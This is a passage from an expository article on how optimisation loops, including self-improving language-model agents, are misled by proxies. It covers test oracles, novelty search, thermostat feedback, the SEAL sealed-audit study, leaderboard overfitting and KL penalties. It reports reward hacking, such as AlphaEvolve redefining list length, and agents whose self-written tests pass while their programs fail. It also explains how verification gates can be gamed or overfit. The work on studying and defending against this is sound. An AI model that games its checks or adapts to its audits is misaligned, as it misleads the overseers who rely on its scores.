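An adversary that doesn't know what the program should do can still look for inputs on which two programs disagree, such as −1 for x and |x|. Rigger and Su (2022), in *Intramorphic Testing*, point out that a mismatch shows that at least one of the programs has a bug. It doesn't show which one. Two programs can also agree and both be wrong, as x and x³ are at −1.

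In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge an output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews partial solutions, including rules that compare two runs of the same program. In this example, someone might know only one small part of the specification, that a number and its negative should give the same output. That rule rejects f(x) = x without anyone supplying the correct answer for −1. It accepts x², but together with the three original tests it determines the output for every input except 0.

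A failing case is much less useful without the correct output. Suppose the adversary reports only that −1 fails. The loop can then produce a program that returns 0 for all negative numbers, which avoids the reported error but is still right on only four inputs. Jha and Seshia note that a loop may need a separate query to get the correct output.

A language model that writes tests by reading a program can easily become an adversary that lacks the specification. Given the faulty program f(x) = x, it might write a test that expects −1 at −1, which the faulty program would pass and the correct one would fail. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) studied 24 Java projects and found that model-written tests mainly captured what the programs did, not what their developers intended. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a follow-up in which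 writing the tests from faulty code cut the share of faults they detected from 25% to about 14%. People often judge such tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run, and a test that records a bug looks fine by both measures.

Giving the model the requirements instead of the code helps. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five language models wrote checks for 10 real Java bugs from a plain-language statement of what the software should do. Their checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. However, the researchers wrote each requirement by comparing the buggy code with its fix, so the models received the information an ordinary tester would lack.

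### Why a score stops rising

A loop's score can level off for three reasons. The candidate may already be as good as people want. The proxy may no longer separate better candidates from worse ones. Or the search may be stuck because the available changes can't reach the higher-scoring candidates that exist.

All three can happen in the absolute-value task. When there were only three tests, f(x) = x passed them all, so they could not guide any further improvement. To see how a search gets stuck, suppose the loop keeps all four tests and writes programs of the form ax + b|x|, changing either a or b by 1 at each step.

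| a | b | What the program returns | Tests passed | Squared error over all seven inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Its input, unchanged | 3 of 4 | 56 |
| 0 | 0 | Always 0 | 0 of 4 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | Double any positive number, otherwise 0 | 0 of 4 | 28 |
| 0 | 1 | The absolute value | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The correct program is two changes away from f(x) = x, but both routes pass through a program that fails every test. The other two possible changes also produce programs that fail every test, so a loop that keeps only improvements stays at f(x) = x. If the loop instead minimised the squared error over all seven inputs, each of the two steps would be an improvement and it would reach the correct program. Whether a candidate is a local maximum therefore depends on both the score and the changes the loop can make.

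A program can score 4 out of 4 whether it is right everywhere or only on the tests. A score of 3 out of 4 at least shows that something is unfinished, but many loops have no known maximum to compare with. For example, nobody knows in advance the lowest error a language model can reach. Even a known maximum may be unreachable by honest means. The agents in Vaid's experiments faced a set of tests that included one no correct program could pass.

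One way to test whether a proxy is exhausted is to replace it and see whether progress resumes. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found that their self-improving agents stalled under a fixed evaluation because every candidate eventually looked about the same. They then let the evaluator improve at set intervals, replacing it only with one that did better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the resulting agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent developed with a similar amount of search under the fixed evaluation. One reviewer came from the new system, but excluding it leaves a similar gap, 42% against 26%. The fixed evaluation had apparently stopped the agents well short of what they could do. In proof writing, the new method matched the old one at first and overtook it only after about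 four times as much search, so the longer search might explain that gain.

In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software engineer Changkun Ou (2026) describes a case that is harder to explain. Ou ran a team of AI agents for a week, with one proposing features and the others writing, testing and documenting them. The agents kept submitting changes, but by the end these had shrunk to things like renaming variables and adjusting the format of log messages. Ou's diagnosis is a local maximum: every step was a slight improvement, but a better design would have needed a leap that the process didn't allow. That may be right, but an exhausted proxy would have left the same record, because every cycle was supposed to produce code that could be merged, and trivial changes meet that standard as well as important ones.

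Some systems treat every plateau as a stuck search. *ExpEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to search for better programs, detects a plateau when its best score has changed by no more than one part in 10,000 over several generations. It then masks or reverses some of its usual kinds of change until the score improves. This makes sense if the search is stuck, but if the proxy is exhausted, the system works harder to raise a score that no longer means much.

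An outside benchmark can help show whether a loop that has levelled off could still do better. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) searches for tight arrangements of circles and fetches the current records from Packomania, a public collection of the best known results. If the system levels off below a record, better arrangements exist. Matching a record doesn't show that an arrangement can't be improved, though, since the system broke ten of the records.

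### Restarts find whatever passes

The usual remedy for a stuck search is to start again somewhere else or to make occasional large jumps. *MadEvolve* (2026), which used language models to improve algorithms for cosmology, reports that asking a model to improve the existing algorithm produced small refinements that rarely escaped local maxima. Asking for radical new approaches led to qualitatively new solutions sooner. Starting again is less useful if every start leads to the same place. When Ou gave agents a clean computer and no goal, Anthropic's Claude always built a version of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of living cells, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list.

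But restarts and jumps escape local maxima of the proxy, and if the highest scores belong to candidates that cheat, a wider search is more likely to find those candidates. The MadEvolve team also found that badly designed metrics readily led to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without serving the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes this as a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. One user told the researchers that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length." The paper also reports that a second AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began, but new hacks emerged during the search.

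The simplest form of restart is to generate a new program from scratch each time the last one fails its tests. Suppose a system does this on 100 programming problems and submits the first program that passes. On the 70 easy problems, each attempt has an 80% chance of being right, and the tests reject every wrong attempt. On the 30 hard ones, each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong but still passing.

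| Attempts allowed | Problems with a passing program | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 55.1 |
| 3 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 3.4 | 66.9 |
| 10 | 82.0 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 76.0 | 23.9 | 52.1 |

The early attempts solve the easy problems. After that almost everything that passes comes from the hard ones, where four out of five passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, three attempts are best, and 100 are worse than one. (If wrong programs cost nothing, more attempts never hurt, because the number of right ones keeps rising.)

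Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, until a program passed the exercise's own tests, then checked that program against a much larger hidden set. When they included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries. These are old models, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three sets of problems. A sound proof checker never passes a wrong proof, so a system that uses one can restart any number of times without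 accepting a wrong proof.

### When the score points the wrong way

A proxy can also mislead a loop even when its maximum is at the right answer. In the table of programs of the form ax + b|x|, the correct program passes the most tests, but following the count of passed tests leads the loop away from both routes to it. Researchers who study evolutionary search call such objectives deceptive.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested what happens when a search ignores its objective. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, selection favoured robots that finished close to the exit. Both mazes had dead ends near the exit, so selection could discard a robot halfway along the correct route in favour of one stuck in a dead end.

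Their alternative, novelty search, rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. A robot's novelty is the average distance between its final position and the k nearest final positions of other robots,

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. The formula doesn't refer to the exit. The researchers ran both versions with the same settings, along with a control with random selection.

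| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | By rewarding novelty | By random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to solve the medium maze, while the ordinary version needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit was no better than selecting robots at random. In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Robots produced by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. Walking far requires a rhythm, but early attempts at one mostly make the robot fall, so selection for distance tended to eliminate them.

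The maze result has held up in later work. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding closeness to the goal never solved a very hard maze, while novelty search solved it in 85 of 100 runs and an even harder one in 48. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest passing its most promising results to an ordinary search.

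### Novelty needs a standard too

Novelty search uses the objective only to check results, not to guide the search. The program stopped when a robot finished within five units of the exit. Without that rule, it would have kept collecting new final positions indefinitely. In the absolute-value task, even if outputs are limited to integers from −3 to 3, the seven inputs allow 823,543 possible behaviors. Novelty search does not favor any of them, so the specification is needed to identify the correct one.

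Novelty search also needs someone to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which suits a maze. When they used only each robot's distance from the exit, the success rate on the hard maze fell to 11 runs in 40, because robots in different places now counted as the same. The measure didn't need to be precise, though. With the maze divided into 16 squares, the search still usually succeeded, but took about three times as long. The outer walls mattered more. When two were removed, robots could earn novelty by wandering around outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than rewarding closeness to the exit.

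*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) points out that if there are more possible objects than a system can ever encounter, what counts as novel depends entirely on how one groups them. Novelty is therefore a proxy, and *OMNI* (2023) applies Goodhart's law to it, noting that an agent can produce endless trivial solutions that differ only superficially. OMNI instead uses a language model trained on human writing to predict what people would find interesting. This brings in information from outside the search, but *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) objects that such systems don't compare the model's judgement with what people actually choose.

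Avoiding a misleading objective may not require a measure of novelty. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) kept the objective and split it into parts. One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A path that reaches 63 squares scores almost perfectly but may look nothing like a complete tour. The researchers divided the board into regions, counted the squares visited in each, and selected paths by their regional scores, taken in random order. A path that did unusually well in one corner could then survive despite a poor total. With 16 or 64 regions, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a popular method that keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. It also reached the best solution sooner in a maze with misleading dead ends, but MAP-Elites explored more widely when the task was to find many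 different behaviours. Boldi and colleagues still had to choose the regions, much as Lehman and Stanley had to choose final positions, but the regional scores add up to the original objective, so each one measures part of the search's goal.

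## External goals and checks the loop cannot change

In the maze and knight's tour experiments, someone outside the search decided what counted as success. Engineers built machines around goals set from outside long before language models existed. The thermostat is the simplest example.

### Negative feedback needs a set value

A thermostat compares its sensor's reading with a set value and switches the heating on when the reading is too low. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls this kind of control negative feedback. The difference between the current state and the goal determines what the system does next, and each correction reduces that difference. The paper argues that a system needs "some signals from the goal" at some point in order to reach it.

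A person sets the target temperature, and nothing the heating does can change it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby likewise assumes throughout *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that outside considerations fix the goal before regulation starts, which is why one machine keeps an incubator hot and another keeps a cold store cold. In his diagrams, the regulator takes one input from whatever disturbs the system and a separate one from whoever sets the target.

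Even with a good goal, a loop's feedback can arrive late. Ashby's example is a heated water bath, which gets no information about a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. Corrections can also be too strong. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots a moving target, overcorrects, and swings wider and wider until it misses altogether. Both problems show up in the readings, so an engineer can find and fix them.

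An error in the sensor does not show up. If the room is at temperature T and the sensor reads b degrees too high, the heating settles when T + b equals the set value s, so

T = s − b.

If the sun warms a thermostat's sensor to 3°C above room temperature and the thermostat is set to 20°C, the heating holds the room at 17°C while the display shows 20. Someone in the room can feel that it is cold, but the thermostat's only input is the sensor reading. To prevent such "ghost readings", the U.S. Department of Energy advises putting thermostats on an interior wall, away from sunlight, draughts and windows.

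A goal enters a loop only through some measure, and protecting the set value doesn't protect the measure. Sunlight can warm a thermostat's sensor, but it does so regardless of what the heating does. The problem is worse in a loop that tries many changes and keeps whatever raises the reading. If one of the available changes warms the sensor directly, it will probably raise the reading more easily than heating the whole room would. It therefore matters whether the loop can alter its measure, whether it has access to the cases the measure uses, and whether it gets enough results from the measure to adapt to it.

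### An agent that writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied loops that can change their own measure. They gave language-model agents a weak program for playing an Atari game and some tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the agent read the code, the test results and earlier feedback, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. Its self-score, from 0 to 1, came from its own tests and was typically the share that passed.

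The researchers also ran each final program through 30 complete games that the agent never saw. They reported these results but never used them to accept or reject a change, so the results could serve as a gold measure.

Seven models each wrote programs for five games, producing 35 final programs. All had self-scores of at least 0.70, yet 15 played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost every point, scoring −21, and its Seaquest program scored 0, where random play averages 68. Its Breakout program averaged 7.4 points, compared with 30.5 for a human player.

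Some agents never found a good program, and their tests stopped being informative while they were still searching. Others found one and then overwrote it. In one run, a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points at Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1 throughout.

A perfect self-score is less damning than it sounds, because an agent's tests may check only that the program runs and moves the paddle. The hidden games also differed from the practice games. For example, a hidden game might repeat the last action whatever the program chose, and the agents had no way of knowing this. These differences probably explain part of the gap between self-scores and results. They don't easily explain the DeepSeek run, in which a program that had handled the hidden conditions got worse and the tests didn't detect it.

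Guo and colleagues tried two rules to make the agents' tests more demanding. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. In Breakout, both rules produced worse results than having no rule for four of the six models tested. An agent can make its tests stricter about situations that rarely arise in play, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than the program it replaces.

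### A sealed audit

The researchers' remedy is called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide which program survives. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the system runs basic validity checks on them.
2. The system runs the agent's tests and records the self-score, but doesn't use it.
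3. The system runs both the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games. Call their average scores b and c.
4. If c ≥ b − δ, the new program and tests replace the old ones. The allowance δ is either a fixed minimum or a fraction ρ of the size of b, whichever is larger.
5. Otherwise the system restores the old program and the old tests together.
6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its submission.

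The audit involves no human judge and no second language model. It is ordinary code that plays the game and records the score. Guo and colleagues set four conditions for it:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The system fixes the audit's games and settings | The agent can choose easy ones |
| The agent can't see the games, settings or scores | It can tailor its program to them |
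| The agent receives only "accept" or "reject" | The audit score becomes a new target |
| A clear regression never replaces the current program | The next round builds on the damage |

The allowance δ keeps bad luck in a few games from blocking a sound change, but it also lets losses accumulate, because the system compares each new program with the current one rather than the best so far. If ρ were 0.1, ten changes in a row could each lower the audit score by 10% and pass, together removing 65% of it. Comparing each new program with the best audited one would prevent this, but a program that had been lucky in the audit would then be hard to replace.

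### Breakout scores with and without the audit

The most complete results are for Breakout. Each figure below is the average final score in the hidden games over three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No protection | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
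| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Scores vary widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL differ by 52 points, more than its average score, so no single row is strong evidence. But all six models did better with SEAL than with no protection, which would happen only once in 64 times if the audit made no difference.

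It is less clear whether the benefit comes from the audit being external. The number of programs tried varied between conditions in the main comparison, so Guo and colleagues held it constant in a smaller experiment with four models. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. By this measure, using the agent's own tests to reject changes and restore the old program provided about four-fifths of SEAL's gain. All three methods reached similar peaks, but the unprotected runs then lost 6.9 points on average, while the other two lost 0.5 or less.

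The two experiments also gave different final scores for the gate based on GPT-5.5's own tests, 7.2 in the first and 19.9 in the second. With differences this large, it would take many more than three runs per model to measure how much an external audit adds to a simple rule for keeping old versions.

In three other games, SEAL raised the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lowered it slightly in one. GPT-5.5's Pong score rose from −21 to −6, but DeepSeek and MiniMax still lost every point. The audit can preserve a good program only if the agent finds one.

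The audit can also rank programs wrongly. In a longer DeepSeek run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the hidden final games from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates. Those rejections were probably right, because the candidates' audit scores were far lower, but SEAL had already discarded the better program.

### Does hiding the score help?

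The last two columns of the Breakout table differ only in whether the agent saw the audit's numerical scores after a rejection. Hiding the scores gave a higher average for five models and a tie for the sixth, DeepSeek. Three of the five differences are small compared with the spread between runs, and the large one, for Doubao, depends on three runs that differed enormously. DeepSeek's tie is also odd, because separate runs would rarely produce the same average and spread. These results are weak evidence for hiding scores.

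*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of agents for machine-learning research, reports a clearer benefit from a related change. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own results, their performance on the final test got worse during long searches. The researchers then kept the scoring data constant and hid it from the agents, and test performance kept improving. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered. The agents still finished about four percentile points below where they would have finished if the researchers had picked solutions by test score. The paper attributes this gap to noise in the scores, with little sign that the agents had adapted to the hidden data.

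Hiding information also makes it harder for the loop to improve, because it no longer has access to which cases failed. *RoboPhD* (2026) calls validation runs "dead" for the search, because they rank candidates without helping to improve the next one. GEPA, an earlier system for evolving AI agents, could try only about seven candidates on a fixed budget when it had 200 validation examples. With 100 examples it could try about 13, and smaller validation sets gave better test scores in all eight comparisons. The paper acknowledges that smaller sets also increase the risk of overfitting, or adapting to the particular examples instead of the task. If the budget is tight, it can make sense to give the loop most of the cases and reserve only a few for deciding what to accept.

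### A limit on evidence that the agent controls

Guo and colleagues also give a limit on how well any gate can work if it uses only what the agent can see. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of all this evidence when a change does no harm, and P₋ the distribution when a change makes the program worse. Write α for the probability that the gate rejects a harmless change and β for the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

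α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

To see why the bound holds, let A be the event that the gate rejects the change. Then α = P₊(A) and β = 1 − P₋(A), so α + β = 1 − (P₋(A) − P₊(A)). The difference in brackets is at most TV by definition, so α + β is at least 1 − TV.

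Suppose an agent's tests all pass after 90% of harmless changes and 85% of harmful ones, and the gate uses only this result. The total variation distance between the results for harmless and harmful changes is 0.05, so the gate's two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting a change only when every test passes reaches that minimum, because the gate rejects 10% of harmless changes (α = 0.10) and accepts 85% of harmful ones (β = 0.85). Accepting everything is hardly worse, with α = 0 and β = 1. A hidden audit that passed 90% of harmless changes and only 20% of harmful ones would have error rates that add up to 0.30.

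This bound is close to the data-processing argument about closed loops, but it is stated in terms of mistakes a developer could count. Guo and colleagues stress that it is conditional. If an agent's own tests separate good changes from bad ones, a gate can use them, and the equal-budget experiment suggests that some did. The bound also applies to external evidence, so an audit whose results look the same after good and bad changes would be no more useful than uninformative self-tests, however carefully it was sealed.

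### Training a better checker

Outside information can be used to train a loop's verifier in advance, and then doesn't have to be present each time the loop makes a decision. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) takes this approach. In its loop, a language model writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the first model tries again, for up to 20 rounds. When the verifier was untrained, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled.

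Wu and Raghunathan noticed that when a model can't find a mistake by itself, it often can after seeing a correct solution. They therefore showed one copy of the verifier a reference solution for each training problem. They trained a second copy, which didn't see the reference, to produce the same verdict and feedback. During testing, the trained verifier worked without reference solutions.

They tested the method on science problems that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had rarely or never solved in earlier attempts.

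| System | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| With an untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| With the trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, about 30 times larger, without a verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

Checking by an untrained copy of the same model added almost nothing. In mathematics, training the verifier only on whether solutions were right or wrong also helped very little, although those labels come from outside the loop, as reference solutions do. A reference solution can also show where an attempt first went wrong, which a right-or-wrong label cannot.

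Another experiment in mathematics shows that feedback from an untrained verifier can be useful if something else supplies the goal. Wu and Raghunathan trained the model that writes the solutions to use feedback, and rewarded it only for correct final answers, so satisfying the verifier would not in itself have increased its reward. Before this training, the model solved 30.4% of the test problems after 20 rounds of checking and revision. This rose to 39.4% when the model had trained with feedback from its own untrained verifier, and to 43.3% when it had trained with the verifier that had learned from reference solutions.

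### How much improvement outside information can buy

Ashby anticipated this point in *What is an intelligent machine?*, whose abstract argues that people and machines can select better than chance only by using information they have received and processed. Aouad and colleagues derived a scaling law that quantifies this dependence for language models trained on human preferences.

In their model, the true rewards of the possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply has a probability p of being a suitable answer to any given prompt. People compare M pairs of replies, and the original policy chooses among suitable replies without regard to their reward. If a new policy uses the comparisons and moves at most K nats of KL divergence from the original, its average gain in true reward, Δ, satisfies

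Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two quantities in the minimum separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which a reply's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. Because the old policy ignores reward, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

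Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. They give no information about any other reply, so choosing one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the suitable replies that people compared, and on average there are at most 2pM of them. The same kind of calculation shows that the best one exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

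Suppose σ is 1 and p is 1%:

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Largest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

With 10,000 comparisons, best-of-64 sampling uses only 3.17 of the 5.3 nats that the data can support, so K sets the limit and the gain is at most 2.52. (Always picking the best of 64 by true reward would gain about 2.3, so the bound is fairly tight here.) Increasing n raises the limit until n reaches about 545. Beyond that, the limit stays at 3.26 regardless of further optimisation, and doubling it would take about 80 billion comparisons. Once there is plenty of data, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, whatever the value of p.

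The bound is a ceiling, so it doesn't predict whether the gold score will level off or fall as a policy optimises further. Aouad and colleagues prove that a good choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their construction takes about √(2M) replies and compares every pair, which ranks them all. For large amounts of data and optimisation, it achieves at least 71% of the maximum.

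The model's least realistic assumption is independence, meaning that comparing two replies reveals nothing about a third. A real reward model can learn from a few comparisons that people dislike rambling and apply that to replies nobody has judged. The formula is therefore not a strict limit for real systems, and its usefulness depends on whether it fits them.

To test the fit, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold measure and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger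 than the evidence for the square root. With the two larger reward models and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

The researchers used the gold score to find the best n for each reward model. In practice, a developer doesn't know p for a real set of prompts, so they can't use the formula to predict where the peak will be. Finding it takes some measurement from outside the comparisons that trained the reward model. The theory also assumes that people choose which replies to compare before they have any information about the rewards, so it doesn't cover iterated RLHF, where later comparisons may well be more useful.

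### How a reused check becomes a proxy

A check that the loop can neither alter nor see can still become less reliable with use, because each result reveals something about it. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and the organiser reveals only whether each submission scores above 50%. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 random answer sheets, and about 100 score above 50% by luck. If the competitor then answers each question by majority vote among those 100 sheets, the new sheet will get about 60% of the secret answers right. Without feedback on a new set of questions, the competitor would still get only about 50% right.

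*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and can overfit to the data behind the leaderboard. Its algorithm publishes a new score only when a submission is significantly better than the team's previous best. Small lucky gains don't change the published score, so teams can't accumulate them.

The possible damage depends on how many different candidates the answers could lead to. Assume that the checks are a random sample of the cases people care about. For one candidate chosen in advance, the probability that its pass rate on N checks exceeds its true pass rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²). If the answers could lead an agent to any of H candidates, the probability that at least one of them is overrated by that much is at most H times larger. To keep it below 5%, the margin has to be

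ε = √( (log H + log 20) / 2N ).

With 1,000 checks and a single candidate, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. After that it depends on how much each answer reveals:

| Answer in each round | Margin after 10 rounds | Margin after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 7.0 points | 19.0 points |
| Accept or reject, stopping after four acceptances | 6.7 points | 9.5 points |
| The exact number of checks passed | 18.1 points | 58.6 points |

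A yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of possible paths, while an exact score can multiply it by 1,001. This supports SEAL's one-word answers better than the Breakout results do. Stopping after a few acceptances helps because a long series of rejections can happen in only one way, so it reveals little.

Two recent papers build this kind of counting into self-improving loops. The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) returns only decisions and divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions. In *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026), only accepted changes alter the system, which limits how many states it can reach. The paper uses this limit to calculate how many validation cases a developer needs before the loop starts.

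These margins are worst cases, and reused checks often hold up much better in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which researchers built new test sets for old machine-learning benchmarks and found that most of the improvements carried over, despite years of reuse. The paper proposes that ordinary research produces ideas simple enough to describe briefly, and a short description has little room for accidents of one test set. To test this, its researchers let one AI agent search freely with a validation set, then gave a second agent only a short prompt and the training data and asked it to reproduce the result. But when they gave the first agent access to the validation data and told it to maximise its validation score at all costs, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on data the agent had not used.

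So how quickly a check becomes less reliable depends on how hard the loop optimizes against it, as well as how often the loop uses it. A person who tries a few sensible ideas will rarely exploit the chance quirks of a test set, but an agent rewarded for its score may try thousands of changes and keep whatever raises it.

*Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for the work of AI agents, illustrates some precautions against this. Its developers divided their tasks into three sets, one for developing changes, one for deciding which to keep, and one for testing. An automatic check rejected any edit that named a particular task or benchmark. The developers kept an edit only if it improved agreement with official labels on the second set, which happened in only four of 32 rounds. Each decision still made the second set a less independent check, but no decision depended on the third.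 Guo and colleagues likewise kept their final games out of SEAL's decisions, which let them detect that the audit had accepted a worse program.

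## Reference points that limit drift

A hidden audit needs some measure of the goal, and for many goals nobody has a good one. Developers can still record where a loop started and limit how far it moves. They measure that distance from a reference point, which is a fixed policy or body of data. Unlike a goal, a reference point doesn't show whether a change was good. If a policy starts with an even split between "yes" and "no", shifting to 90% "yes" or to 90% "no" moves it 0.37 nats, whichever answer is right.

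The case for limiting drift is that people compared the proxy with the goal near the starting point, so they have most reason to trust the proxy there. Two common reference points are the policy a training run began with and the data collected before models' own output entered the training set.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty in Gans's example is the usual way to hold a policy near its starting point in RLHF. With p(y) for the starting policy's probability of reply y, q(y) for the new policy's, and r(y) for the reward, training maximises

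E_q[r] − λ · KL(q ‖ p).

The solution is the reweighting that gave the probabilities in that example:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it to get r(y) = λ log(q*(y)/p(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

λ log Z − λ · KL(q ‖ q*).

Only the KL divergence depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best policy.

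*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, compares the probabilities of two outputs under this solution. Z cancels, which leaves

q*(y₁) / q*(y₂) = p(y₁) / p(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / λ ).

Suppose the reward is a reply's true value plus an error. The exponent then contains a difference in value and a difference in error, and λ divides both. If two replies are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one by a point, that reply ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1 and 55 times as likely at λ = 0.25. A larger λ weakens the effects of error and real quality equally. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty raised the gold score no more than stopping early did.

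The limit also depends on keeping the reference point fixed. Suppose developers train a policy, make the result their new reference point, and train again on the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ) again, so m rounds produce the same policy as one round with a penalty of λ/m. In Gans's example with three answers, one round at λ = 0.035 gave an average acceptability of 0.862. Seven such rounds, each using the previous result as its reference point, would give the policy for λ = 0.005, which returns the bad answer 69% of the time and has an average acceptability of 0.555. Restarting every round from the original policy, which worked best in iterated RLHF, avoids this accumulated drift.

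### When the reward has a heavy tail

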